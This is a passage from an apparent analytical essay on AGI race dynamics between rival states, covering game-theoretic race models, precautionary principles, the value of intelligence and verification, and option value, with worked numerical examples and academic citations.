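He then adds repeated play, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might come with breakthroughs on the path to AGI. Each makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. Conditions in which the two countries might cooperate to prevent AGI from spreading appear only when he includes risks that build up over time and threaten both, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

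Root agrees with Abraham and colleagues that a large shared danger makes cooperation possible. They differ on repetition, which can support restraint in the earlier model but increases instability in Root's. This may be because repetition helps only players who can still punish cheating, and a wonder weapon might take that ability away.

Root's first result also bears on MAIM, the deterrence regime that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). In his opening game, both sides carry out the sabotage instead of just threatening it, and both end up worse off.

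A rival's fear could lead it to strike, and the chooser has some control over that fear. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack on AI development into three groups. A state can make an attack look likely to fail, for example by hardening or hiding its facilities. It can threaten to retaliate, though this works badly against sabotage that nobody can trace. Or it can reassure the rival and reward it for holding back, for instance by sharing technology. Hardening can alarm the rival, as Hendrycks and Khoja warned, so the security dilemma also applies to Mueller's first method.

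### When neither side knows how worried the other is

In the models above, both countries know how dangerous haste is, and each knows that the other does too. Other research covers races without that shared knowledge. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman started much of it in 2016 with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which several teams choose how many safety precautions to skip. Abraham and colleagues describe it as a foundational account of how research capability, enmity between teams and uncertain information affect the risk of disaster. Surprisingly, the danger in the model can grow as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, since a team that knows the race is close has more reason to take risks. Abraham and colleagues object that the model does not explain why teams invest in the race at all. In 2024, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager examined how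 changing what the racers know can promote cooperation.

The payoff table above can show why such uncertainty matters. Suppose each country knows how harmful it thinks haste is but doesn't know its rival's view, only how common each view is among countries like its rival. The gain from haste is still 12, and the shares of countries holding each view are invented.

| Cost of haste, in the country's own view | Share of countries | Restrains itself only if the rival does with probability above |
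|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30% | never restrains itself |
| 16 | 20% | 0.75 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.60 |
| 30 | 25% | 0.40 |

The first group hurries whatever happens, so the chance of meeting a restrained rival is at most 0.70. That is too low for the second group, so it hurries too, and the chance falls to 0.50. That is too low for the third group, and when it hurries the chance falls to 0.25, which is too low for the fourth. Every country ends up hurrying, although 70% would have preferred mutual restraint to hurrying.

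This is the multiplier that Schelling was looking for, but it is fragile. If 20% of countries were in the first group and 30% in the second, up to 80% of countries could restrain themselves. That would make a restrained rival likely enough for the second group to show restraint too, so fear need not spread. Persuading a few sceptics that haste is dangerous could change everyone's conduct, provided the others hear about it. Public warnings that the rival will never slow down could have the opposite effect. Jervis observes that a hunter who voices suspicion of the others makes them more likely to desert.

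### Promises that depend on the rival

A chooser can try to influence the rival's reaction by announcing in advance how it will react itself. It might promise restraint unconditionally, or only if the rival also shows restraint. The next table applies the race model to a rival that moves first and knows the chooser's promise. The figures are the chooser's payoffs when the rival picks its best reply.

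| Chooser's promise | *c* = 8 | *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 70 |
| Restraint whatever the rival does | 50 | 70 |
| The same pace as the rival, with no way out | 70 | 70 |

When *c* is 20, the chooser only needs to be able to see the rival's move. The rival knows that the chooser will want to copy it, so it picks restraint. When *c* is 8, the rival can get 74 by racing alone if the chooser promises restraint unconditionally, so it has a reason to race. If the chooser instead makes a binding promise to match the rival's move, the rival gets 70 from restraint and 62 from racing, so it picks restraint.

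The weak point is the condition that the promise leaves the chooser "with no way out". Once the rival has restrained itself, the chooser could earn 74 by breaking its word. A penalty of more than 4 points would deter it, but the rival would have to believe in the penalty. Patell and Guest set the same requirement for a promise not to use a decisive advantage, but the temptation here is much smaller because the promise concerns only the pace of development. The chooser must also be able to survive a short period in which the rival has hurried and it has not. Spending on defence helps make the promise safe enough to keep.

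A condition is harder to meet when it depends on several rivals. If a company will slow down only when all five of its competitors do, and each does so independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all five slow down is 0.59. A company that requires a chance of at least 0.6 would therefore race, even though it thinks each competitor is very likely to slow down.

A company could instead promise to pause only while it has a clear lead. This condition makes sense for that company because a developer that would probably come first anyway gains little from haste. If its chance of beating a hasty rival while showing restraint were 45% instead of 30%, *g* would fall from 12 to 3, and with *c* = 20 it would need only a 15% chance that the rival would hold back. But at most one company can have a clear lead. If every developer adopted this condition, none would pause in a close race, when the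 pressure to neglect safety is greatest. A promise to match the others' restraint could still work in such a race if each developer could tell whether the others were keeping it.

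## What precautionary principles recommend

Regulators often have to decide about a chemical or a technology before anyone knows how harmful it is. Precautionary principles are rules for such decisions, and people usually sum them up as "better safe than sorry". They entered international law in the 1980s, mainly to protect the environment, after regulators had waited too long for proof that substances such as asbestos were dangerous. A chooser who can't put a number on *h* may want such a rule for dealing with a rival, but she first has to decide which course is the safe one.

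### The versions and their common parts

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes many versions. Three of them matter most here:

- At the Rio summit of 1992, governments agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it.
- A 1998 conference at Wingspread, attended by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.
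- In 2003 the philosopher Martin Peterson formulated a catastrophe bar, which removes any option that has a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed level.

The Rio version rules out only one argument for waiting, the catastrophe bar rules out whole options, and shifting the burden of proof falls somewhere between them. Shifting the burden can require a developer to meet some agreed standard rather than prove safety with certainty. It also changes incentives, because a company that may sell a product until somebody proves harm has a reason not to look for it.

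All these versions need a threshold of harm, a standard of evidence and a remedy. Toxicologists have a routine for setting them. They take a dose that seems acceptable in animals and divide it, usually by 100, to get a limit for people. No such routine exists for rival states. One minister may think a satellite photograph of a new data centre is enough evidence for export controls, and another may think it is enough for an air strike.

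Even people who agree on the possible outcomes can disagree about which act is cautious. Sven Ove Hansson's example is a dying lake that iron acetate might save. The lake's death is worth −12, and the chemical's harm to land animals is worth −5.

| Option | Only the chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

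Hansson identifies precaution with maximin, which recommends doing nothing because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the chemical. Chisholm and Clarke identify it with minimax regret, which recommends adding the chemical because its greatest regret is 5, compared with 7 for doing nothing.

### Precaution for and against a first strike

The same conflict arises over AI. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that because AI might cause human extinction, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to leave it unregulated. A stricter version, quoted by Boyer-Kassem (2017) in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, would phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could plausibly lead to a catastrophe. This rule would cover both building superintelligence and bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed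 state. Yet if a rival refused to stop building superintelligence, a government could cite the same rule as its reason to attack.

Governments have already applied precautionary reasoning to weapons. Stern and Wiener (2006) argue in *Precaution Against Terrorism* that the United States in effect adopted the precautionary principle in its National Security Strategy of September 2002, which called for anticipatory action "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". They observe that the Bush administration dismissed precaution on climate change but relied on it in Iraq, while many European Greens did the reverse. David Runciman made a similar point in the London Review of Books (2004), writing that Tony Blair's case for the Iraq war could be put in the neutral language of precaution.

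The most extreme form of this reasoning became known as the one percent doctrine, after a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind. According to Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said in 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain.

In the running table, the doctrine would replace an *h* of 0.01 with 1. This would change the recommendation from engagement, with an expected utility of 89, to attack, with an expected utility of only 20. The doctrine also contradicts itself, because there is at least a 1% chance that the rival is restrained, and treating that as certain would lead the chooser to engage.

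A 1% chance that a rival is aggressive can justify drastic action if one mistake would be far worse than the other. When *h* is 0.01, attacking is better than containment only if containing an aggressive rival loses more than 99 times as much as attacking a restrained one. In the running table, the first mistake loses 10 points and the second loses 35. The first loss would have to exceed 3,465 points, but the scale stops at 100. Anyone who wants to attack on a 1% chance must therefore believe attacking a restrained rival would lose almost nothing.

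The American and British governments also shifted the burden of proof, requiring Saddam Hussein to show that he had no weapons of mass destruction instead of requiring inspectors to find them. Stern and Wiener point out that this would have been hard, because disclosing weapons would have raised fears that he was hiding more, and denying that he had any would have looked like stonewalling. American intelligence agencies were not persuaded when inspectors found nothing. The official search ended in January 2005, and Stern and Wiener conclude that the invasion seems to have rested on a serious false positive, a threat that turned out not to exist.

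No fair test can count every possible answer as evidence of a rival's hostile aims. The values of *h* that a chooser would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is, must average to the value she holds now. So if one answer would raise *h*, another must lower it. A government that demands proof of restraint from a rival should decide beforehand which answer would reassure it.

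Lowering the standard of evidence reduces false negatives (overlooked threats) but increases false positives. Stern and Wiener think earlier false negatives contributed to the error over Iraq. They cite eleven cases between 1949 and 2003 in which a weapons programme was more advanced than intelligence analysts had believed. The attacks of September 2001 had just shown how much harm a missed threat could do. Analysts may also exaggerate to protect themselves. The retired Israeli general Shlomo Brom observed that those who predict the worst become heroes if they are right, and hardly anyone minds if they are wrong. An estimate of *h* made soon after an intelligence failure may therefore be too high.

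Olivier Godard objects that the war does not fit the more sophisticated versions of the precautionary principle, such as the European Commission's of 2000, which require risk analysis, proportionate measures and a weighing of costs and benefits. Stern and Wiener reply that it fits the more aggressive versions that lack such requirements. They propose assessing all the risks that an action would reduce or create, and having experts review counterterrorism measures much as the White House reviews environmental rules. The reviewers would have to count a needless war as a possible harm.

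A United Nations panel considered the same question in 2004. It accepted that waiting for a threat to become imminent can be too dangerous, but it wanted states to take the evidence to the Security Council instead of attacking alone, warning that "allowing one to so act is to allow all." This warning applies to AI because a rival could use the chooser's own rule to justify striking first. The panel's procedure would not help much between the United States and China, though, since each can veto the Council's authorization of an attack on itself.

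### A catastrophe bar in the running table

Peterson's bar looks more definite than a general call for caution, because an option either passes it or fails. The table shows which options still pass as the bar rises.

| Remove any option whose worst payoff is | Options left |
|---|---|
| 5 or less | Pre-empt, Contain, Defend |
| 20 or less | Contain, Defend |
| 30 or less | Contain |
| 40 or less | none |

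A bar at 5 removes only engagement, so the attack is still allowed. A bar at 20 removes both engagement and the attack, and the chooser then needs another rule to decide between containment and defence. A bar at 40 removes every option, even though the chooser still has to act.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this charge of paralysis in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*. He thinks the principle offers no guidance because "it forbids all courses of action, including inaction". It seems to give guidance only when people look at the risks on one side, such as a rival with a decisive advantage in the engagement row or a needless war in the pre-emption row.

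The paralysis can start at a much lower bar. The payoffs for pre-emption, and perhaps for containment, are averages that include a war worth 5. If the analyst applies the bar to every possible outcome instead of to the averages, a bar at 5 could rule out pre-emption, containment and engagement. She could keep defence only if she were sure that no weapon, foreseeable or not, could overcome it. Since any non-zero probability of an outcome that bad is enough to rule out an option, she probably couldn't keep it.

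One remedy is a test that excludes far-fetched dangers. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that several writers have proposed one, including Henry Shue, who calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement". An analyst should apply the cut-off to the total risk of catastrophe from each option. If she applies it to each scenario separately, a 1% cut-off lets her dismiss a 3% risk of catastrophe by splitting it into four scenarios of 0.75% each.

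### Repairs

Stephen Gardiner limits the precautionary principle to cases that meet Rawls's three conditions for maximin, and adds that the outcomes must be realistic. He gives the everyday example of insurance, where a householder pays only a small premium if the house never burns down.

Containment is insurance that requires a much larger sacrifice, since it gives up 35 points if the rival is restrained. The chooser in the running example cares about those points, so the case fails Rawls's condition that the chooser care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and Gardiner's principle does not apply. It could apply to someone who thinks that no ordinary gain can make up for living under a hostile power. Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition this way, as a claim that some outcomes are too bad for gains to outweigh. Gardiner's conditions therefore rule out many foolish uses of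 maximin, but people can still disagree about whether a particular rivalry meets them.

Daniel Steel's version addresses paralysis with two proportionality requirements. Consistency requires that the same version of the principle not forbid the precaution itself. Efficiency requires choosing, among the precautions that pass this test, the one that gives up the least. Suppose the harm to avoid is any payoff of 20 or less, and the mere possibility of that harm is enough to justify a precaution. Engagement fails, and so does attacking to avoid the dangers of engagement, because an attack can also yield 20. Containment and defence pass. If the rival is restrained, defence gives up 20 points and containment gives up 35, so defence is the efficient choice.

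When every option fails, Steel would have the chooser first set a safety target, then pick the weakest standard of evidence that still lets some precaution pass. This avoids paralysis, but an ambitious target can lead to war. Suppose the target is a payoff of at least 45 and *h* is 0.7. Engagement, defence and containment all miss the target if the rival is aggressive, so each has a 0.7 chance of harm. Pre-emption misses it only if the rival is restrained, a chance of 0.3. If the chooser counts only harms with a probability above 0.3, only pre-emption passes. Yet its expected utility is 41, lower than containment's 44.5. The target treats payoffs of 40 and 5 as equally bad, so it ignores most of the harm that containment prevents.

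Sunstein himself keeps a narrower rule, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. As Druzin and colleagues describe it, regulators allow a large margin of safety but choose the cheapest way to get it. If 20 or less counts as a catastrophe, this rule also favours defence. It is less helpful when every option risks a catastrophe of unknown probability, as when defences are weak and a failed attack means nuclear war.

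Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would use the principle only against ruin, meaning harm that is both irreversible and systemic, such as human extinction. For local and recoverable harms they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They treat ruin differently because small risks accumulate. If each exposure carries an independent probability *p* of ruin, then

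chance of ruin after *n* exposures = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at one in ten thousand, the cumulative chance is about 10% after 1,000 exposures and 63% after 10,000. A standoff with a 1% risk of extinction each year would also have a 63% chance of causing extinction within a century. So a chooser shouldn't judge a policy of repeated threats by the risk of a single threat.

But ruin becomes practically certain only if the yearly risk doesn't shrink quickly enough. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk never reaches 2%. This favours policies that reduce the danger over time, such as better verification, even if they are no safer than the alternatives in the first year.

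Taleb and colleagues go further and treat ruin as infinitely bad, so that no finite gain can outweigh any chance of it. This leads back to paralysis, because every option with some chance of ruin has the same infinite expected loss. In the earlier race example, racing had a 0.25 chance of catastrophe and restraint 0.05, yet the two would rank equally, although restraint is plainly safer. The chooser can avoid this by minimising the chance of ruin, but that rule is close to Bostrom's maxipok rule and shares its problems.

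Taleb and colleagues restrict their principle to ruin, which rules out many arguments for attacking a rival. An aggressive state that dominates its region does terrible harm, but not ruin in their sense. Loss of control over superintelligence could be ruin, whoever builds it, so their principle bears more directly on the race than on the rival's aims. What counts as ruin can still be controversial. They include genetically modified crops but largely exclude nuclear energy.

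### Is the principle incoherent?

In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein calls the strongest forms of the precautionary principle incoherent. Peterson uses the word in a more technical sense in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He lists conditions that a reasonable decision rule should meet and uses two theorems to show that no version of the principle can meet them all when a decision may have fatal outcomes.

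Suppose a strict precautionary rule always prefers the option with the lower chance of a fatal outcome. Option A has a 1% chance of a fatal outcome and is otherwise worth 90 points. Option B has a slightly smaller chance and is otherwise worth 40. The rule prefers B, however slight the difference in risk. But many people think that some reduction in risk would be just enough to make up for the lost 50 points, so that A and B would be equally good, and this view is inconsistent with the rule.

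Peterson's premise about such trade-offs is called an Archimedean condition. Boyer-Kassem objects that it may fail when a fatal outcome is incommensurable with ordinary ones, meaning that they can't be weighed on a common scale. He also argues that Peterson's treatment of uncertainty isn't general enough and that Peterson has misdescribed the principle. In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), Peterson answers that Boyer-Kassem has not questioned the logic of his theorem. That is correct, but a valid proof only shows that one of the premises must be rejected. Boyer-Kassem maintained his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). Stewart writes in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) that philosophers still disagree about what Peterson has established.

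Stefánsson (2018) reaches a more cautious conclusion in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*. His own impossibility results show how hard it is to combine the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. The reader can take them as a reason to reject either the principle or the trade-offs. The running table puts every outcome on one scale from 0 to 100, so anyone who accepts its numbers for expected-utility calculations has accepted the trade-offs and can't also follow the strict rule.

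Peterson does defend a principle about belief. He proposes that decision-makers, though not scientists, should aim for beliefs that are likely to protect human health, even if those beliefs are less likely to be true. This may work for a chemical, when the cautious error is to ban something harmless, but it is dangerous advice about a rival. If the evidence supports an *h* of 0.5 and a government believes 0.8 out of caution, it will choose an attack worth 35 over defence worth 50. It could equally well be cautious about the attack and assume that sabotage will fail.

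### A legal duty to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution is already a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They can cite several rulings. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to a state's duty of due diligence, which it applied when there were "plausible indications of potential risks". In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights relied on the principle when it found that Romania had failed to assess certain industrial risks seriously and to inform the public.

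Other decisions are less helpful to their case. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had yet ruled authoritatively that precaution is a principle of general or customary law. In a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held in 2010 that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that a reversed burden lacks sufficient international support, but they recommend one for AI because developers are best placed to understand their products. They would keep AI products off the market until people fully understand the potential adverse effects. Read literally, that might exclude every advanced system. On a weaker reading of the law, precaution entitles states to restrict AI but does not oblige them to.

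John McGinnis argues against precaution on the grounds that AI brings certain and substantial benefits, while experts disagree about whether it poses an existential risk at all. Druzin and colleagues answer that the Rio version of the principle requires measures to be cost-effective, meaning that they achieve a given level of safety at low cost. The level of safety itself doesn't have to pass a cost-benefit test.

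Another objection is that if one state slows its AI development and its rival doesn't, the danger may move abroad. In the race model, one-sided restraint makes the hasty rival more likely to finish first and may not reduce the risk of catastrophe. The objection is weaker if only the first AI to arrive is dangerous, and it is also weaker when applied to rules that barely slow development, such as requiring protection against theft.

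The law offers a partial answer, because the duty Druzin and colleagues describe applies to every state and includes cooperation. When Ireland challenged a British nuclear plant in 2001, the sea tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the risks and work out how to deal with them. Applied to AI, that reasoning supports engagement, at least in sharing information about accidents. But a duty to cooperate doesn't ensure that a rival will comply. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, has no jurisdiction over the United States or China.

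### Outcomes nobody has listed

The versions so far all deal with harms that someone has already thought of. In 2013, Simon Grant and John Quiggin gave another reason for precaution. Suppose people understand the consequences of one option well, while those of another depend heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks will make the second option look better than it is.

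Dominitz and Manski (2026) turn this into a calculation in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. They add a residual state that stands for everything the analyst has not listed. Each state gets a weight from 0 to 1, its degree of membership, which measures how seriously the chooser takes it as a possibility. Unlike probabilities, these weights need not add up to 1. The chooser doesn't know the payoffs in the residual state, but she may be able to bound how much better one option would do there than another.

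Consider pre-emption and containment, with invented weights of 0.2 for a restrained rival, 0.8 for an aggressive one and 0.1 for the residual state. Without the residual state, the weighted payoffs add up to 44 for pre-emption and 43 for containment, so the attack leads by 1 point. Containment overtakes it if

0.1 × (smallest advantage of containment in the residual state) > 1

If the chooser is confident that unlisted surprises would leave the attack at least 20 points worse than containment, containment wins. If she thinks the attack could turn out anywhere from 60 points worse to 20 points better, the method does not rank either option above the other.

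Weighted minimax regret uses the largest possible advantage of containment in the residual state, rather than the smallest. On the listed types, the attack has a maximum weighted regret of 0.2 × 35 = 7 and containment has 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the attack again leads slightly. Containment wins if the residual state could make the attack more than 80 points worse than containment, because the attack's weighted regret would then exceed 0.1 × 80 = 8.

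Dominitz and Manski reject a weighted form of maximin because even a state with zero weight can affect the choice. If payoffs range from 0 to 100, multiplying that state's payoffs by zero gives every option a worst case of 0, so all the options tie.

An attack on a nuclear-armed state's AI programme has no precedent, so the analyst's list of its consequences is probably incomplete. The list for letting a rival reach superintelligence is probably incomplete too, because superintelligence might produce weapons that nobody has imagined. A reader of Quiggin's blog post *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (2004) raised a similar objection about Iraq, that the analysis depends heavily on which course counts as the status quo and which as the innovation. If the chooser doesn't know which option is more exposed to surprises, she can't tell whether containment's advantage in the residual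 state is positive or negative. Dominitz and Manski also admit that people may find it hard to choose a weight for that state, and they plan to study whether real decision-makers can use such weights.

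## Whether to wait and learn first

Precaution often means delay. Delay can give the chooser time to learn more about the rival, but that helps only if what she learns could change her choice and she can still act on it.

### What information is worth

Suppose *h* is 0.4. A chooser who has to act now engages, for an expected utility of 56. If a perfectly reliable spy first told her the rival's type, she would engage a restrained rival for 90 and attack an aggressive one for 50. Before hearing the answer she can expect

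0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74

The value of information is the gain in expected utility from having it before choosing, here 74 − 56 = 18 points. She should give up at most that much to learn the rival's type. If she would never attack, she would contain an aggressive rival and score 40 points, and the spy's answer would be worth only 14.

Real sources make mistakes. Suppose an intelligence agency is right 80% of the time, whichever type the rival is.

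1. The agency reports aggression with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and restraint with probability 0.56.
2. A report of aggression raises *h* to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. A report of restraint lowers it to 0.08/0.56, or about 0.14.
3. At 0.73 the best option is containment, worth 44.1. At 0.14 it is engagement, worth 77.9.
4. The average is 0.44 × 44.1 + 0.56 × 77.9 = 63, so the report is worth 7 points.

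Now suppose the agency detects an aggressive rival only half the time and still raises a false alarm about 20% of restrained ones. It reports aggression with probability 0.32. If it does, *h* is 0.625 and containment is worth 45.6. Otherwise, *h* is 0.29 and engagement is worth 65. The average is 58.8, so the report is worth only 2.8.

| Aggressive rival detected | False alarms | *h* after report of aggression | *h* after report of restraint | Value |
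|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.73 | 0.14 | 7 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.63 | 0.29 | 2.8 |
| 24% | 20% | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0 |

In the last row the agency's report is still informative, but engagement remains at least as good as any other option whatever the agency reports. None of the imperfect sources would lead the chooser to attack. To push *h* from 0.4 to above 0.78, a source equally reliable for both types would have to be right more than 84% of the time.

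Information is worth most to someone who is undecided. Learning the rival's type for certain is worth 20 points when *h* is between 0.44 and 0.60, but only 4.5 when *h* is 0.1.

### Signals that an aggressive rival would copy

Detection rates depend on the rival as well as the agency, because an aggressive rival will try to look restrained. Whether it succeeds depends largely on how much it must give up to do so.

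Suppose, with invented numbers, that being trusted is worth 10 to a restrained rival and 30 to an aggressive one, which could use the time to gain a decisive advantage. A gesture that makes both types lose the same amount, such as scrapping some missiles, can't show that a rival is restrained. If the loss is less than 10, both types make the gesture, and if it is between 10 and 30, only the aggressive type does. Accepting inspections can show restraint because a rival with something to hide loses more from them. If a restrained rival would lose 5 in revealed secrets and an aggressive one would lose 35, because it would have to abandon a hidden programme, only the restrained rival will accept them.

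Patell and Guest consider sunk costs, such as the scrapped missiles, and instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, poorly suited to showing restraint. They think reducible costs are more promising. A state pays these in advance and recovers part of them if it keeps its word, as with assets in escrow. Regular talks are weaker evidence, but they may show whether a government's aims are changing.

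### What verification can add

Verification of computing power means checking how many AI chips a country has and what it uses them for. A chip count measures only capability until the two sides agree on a limit. After that, it is also evidence about *h*, because an aggressive rival is more likely to exceed the limit. Without a limit, the count mainly helps the chooser estimate how long she can safely wait.

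Patell and Guest explain that a promise to build only AI systems that refuse to help threaten other countries would be hard to verify. To rule out secret systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the country. Checking a known system once isn't enough, because anyone with access to the model can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. Chips that enforce limits on what AI systems can do might take several years to develop.

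Inspectors who visit only declared sites would miss a secret data centre. Missed detections like this cut the value of the agency's report from 7 points to 2.8, so inspecting only declared sites could add little value, even if the findings there were always correct.

### Option value

Information that arrives after an irreversible step may come too late to be useful. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year showed that a reversible step therefore has extra value when the chooser expects to learn more. Economists call this option value or quasi-option value.

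The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the value of waiting with a forest that a government can clear now or keep for now. Keeping it permanently is worth 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it later is worth 140 in either case. To complete the example, suppose both cases are equally likely and clearing the forest now is worth 200. Keeping it permanently has an expected value of 190, so an analyst who compared only those two choices would clear it now. But waiting to find out is worth 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 140 = 230.

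Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short proof that option value can't be negative. If *K* is the later benefit of keeping the forest and *C* the later benefit of clearing it, then

E[max(*K*, *C*)] ≥ max(E[*K*], E[*C*])

The left side is the expected benefit of choosing after learning *K* and *C*, and the right side is the expected benefit of choosing beforehand. Choosing later can't give a lower expected benefit, because the chooser could still pick what she would have picked earlier. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion. Fisher also shows that this option value is equivalent to the value of being able to postpone an investment, which financial economists treat like an option to buy a share.

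In the running example, suppose that engagement is irreversible and that spending a year on defence first lowers the expected payoff by 3 points, whichever option follows. If the agency with 80% accuracy will report within the year, waiting is worth 63 − 3 = 60, compared with 56 for engaging now. Without the report, waiting would be worth 56 − 3 = 53. Fisher would call the 7 points added by the report the option value. Under the OECD's definition, the option value is only the 4 points by which waiting beats the best immediate choice. If the report will come instead from the agency that misses half of aggressive rivals, waiting is worth 55.8, slightly less than the 56 from engaging now, so the chooser should engage at once.

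This matches the rule in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) that an investor should commit only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information she would gain by waiting. If the chooser could leave the deal without loss, she wouldn't need to wait, because she could engage now and switch later, as in the adaptive plan with inspectors.

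Option value may still matter less than estimating the payoffs correctly. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about the forest's value. In the running table, raising the payoff for engaging an aggressive rival from 5 to 15 would add 4 points to the expected payoff of engagement at *h* = 0.4, as much as the year's delay adds.

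### Which options can be undone

If war is the main fear, the four options run from most to least reversible roughly as follows.

| Option | What the chooser can undo | What may be permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | Spending, which it can stop or redirect | A lead the rival gains in the meantime |
| Contain | Export controls, which it can lift | Lost trust, and the chip industry the rival builds in response |
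| Engage | The agreement, which it can leave | Secrets it has shared, and a lead the rival gains under the deal |
| Pre-empt | Very little | Deaths, lasting hostility and perhaps a nuclear war |

Someone who mainly fears the rival's lead would dispute this order and put containment first. Defence and engagement both leave the rival's programme running, and the effects of a decisive advantage for the rival might be as permanent as those of a war. She might also rank sabotaging a single training run above engagement, because sabotage would only delay the rival if it didn't start a war.

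Climate policy raises the same difficulty, as the OECD points out. Postponing emission cuts avoids unrecoverable costs but allows irreversible warming, so option value gives no general reason to do nothing. How the options rank depends on which irreversible loss is likely to come first. If the rival is ten years from AGI, the chooser can defend herself and keep learning, but if the rival is only six months away, waiting may close off more options than containment does.

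### A model in which waiting loses its value

Companies use real-options analysis to decide when to make investments they can't undo, and it normally recommends more patience when the future is more uncertain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies it to a race between two countries, each able to deploy AGI first at a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth *V*, of which the second country gets a share *S*. Otherwise each country loses *D*. The expected payoffs are

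first country: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

second country: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The model assumes that both countries are risk-neutral, that *V* fluctuates randomly over time, and that π rises with time spent on safety research, at a diminishing rate. The last assumption ought to favour waiting, but if the rival is going to deploy anyway, a country that waits faces the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, and also loses the prize.

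With *I* = 10, π = 0.8, *D* = 200 and *S* = 0, again as illustrative values, and *V* = 40, the first country expects −18 and the second −40, so each would rather be first even though it expects a loss. Being first is better than being second whenever *V* is above 12.5, however large *D* is, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only when *V* is above 62.5. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling *D* raises the upper limit to 112.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

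Countries that believe they are safer than their rivals have another reason to hurry. If a country puts its own π at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, going first seems to save it 0.1 × 200 = 20 points. That saving grows with *D*, so an accident that convinced everyone of the danger could speed up the race.

The paper's main remedy is to make the first country liable for both countries' losses. With the original *D* of 200, a planner who counted both countries' losses would deploy only if *V* were above 112.5. A private liability of 2*D*, or 400, would give the first country the same threshold. The paper concedes that nobody could post collateral equal to twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and suggests the rule as a guide for survivable accidents.

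Its text and formula also describe different penalties. In the text, a country loses its deposit if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster follows. In the formula, it loses the deposit only if the AGI is unsafe, which has a probability of 0.2 here. If a country always lost its deposit for deploying without a certificate, a deposit of 80 would be enough to deter it.

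Sharing the prize would also work, though in this example the second country would need about 44% of it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) instead proposes a voluntary scheme that would use part of the gains from the race to pay for faster safety research.

The model doesn't calculate what the option to wait is worth, which the paper leaves for later research. Its thresholds compare going first with going second at a single moment, so they don't depend on the random movement of *V*. The comparison also omits the case in which both countries wait. When *V* is 40, a country gets 0 if both wait, which is better than −18. Racing is then the best choice only for a country that expects its rival to deploy, as in the earlier coordination game.

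Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, work out when two rivals might hold off. In their model, two firms advance a technology until each stops for good, and the risk of a disaster that ruins both depends on how far the leader has gone. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and it is common knowledge that both are rational, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs what a firm could gain by advancing alone. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too.

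If firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, a firm that stops may wait too long for the other to follow, so racing until disaster can become self-sustaining. Faster detection ensures that both stop eventually, though each would prefer to stop second. If each firm thinks the other may be a type that never stops, low trust leads to disaster. At intermediate trust, the firms may both stop immediately or race to disaster. A modest improvement in detection can then rule out an immediate stop because firms lose less by waiting for each other, and only much faster detection makes an immediate stop possible again.

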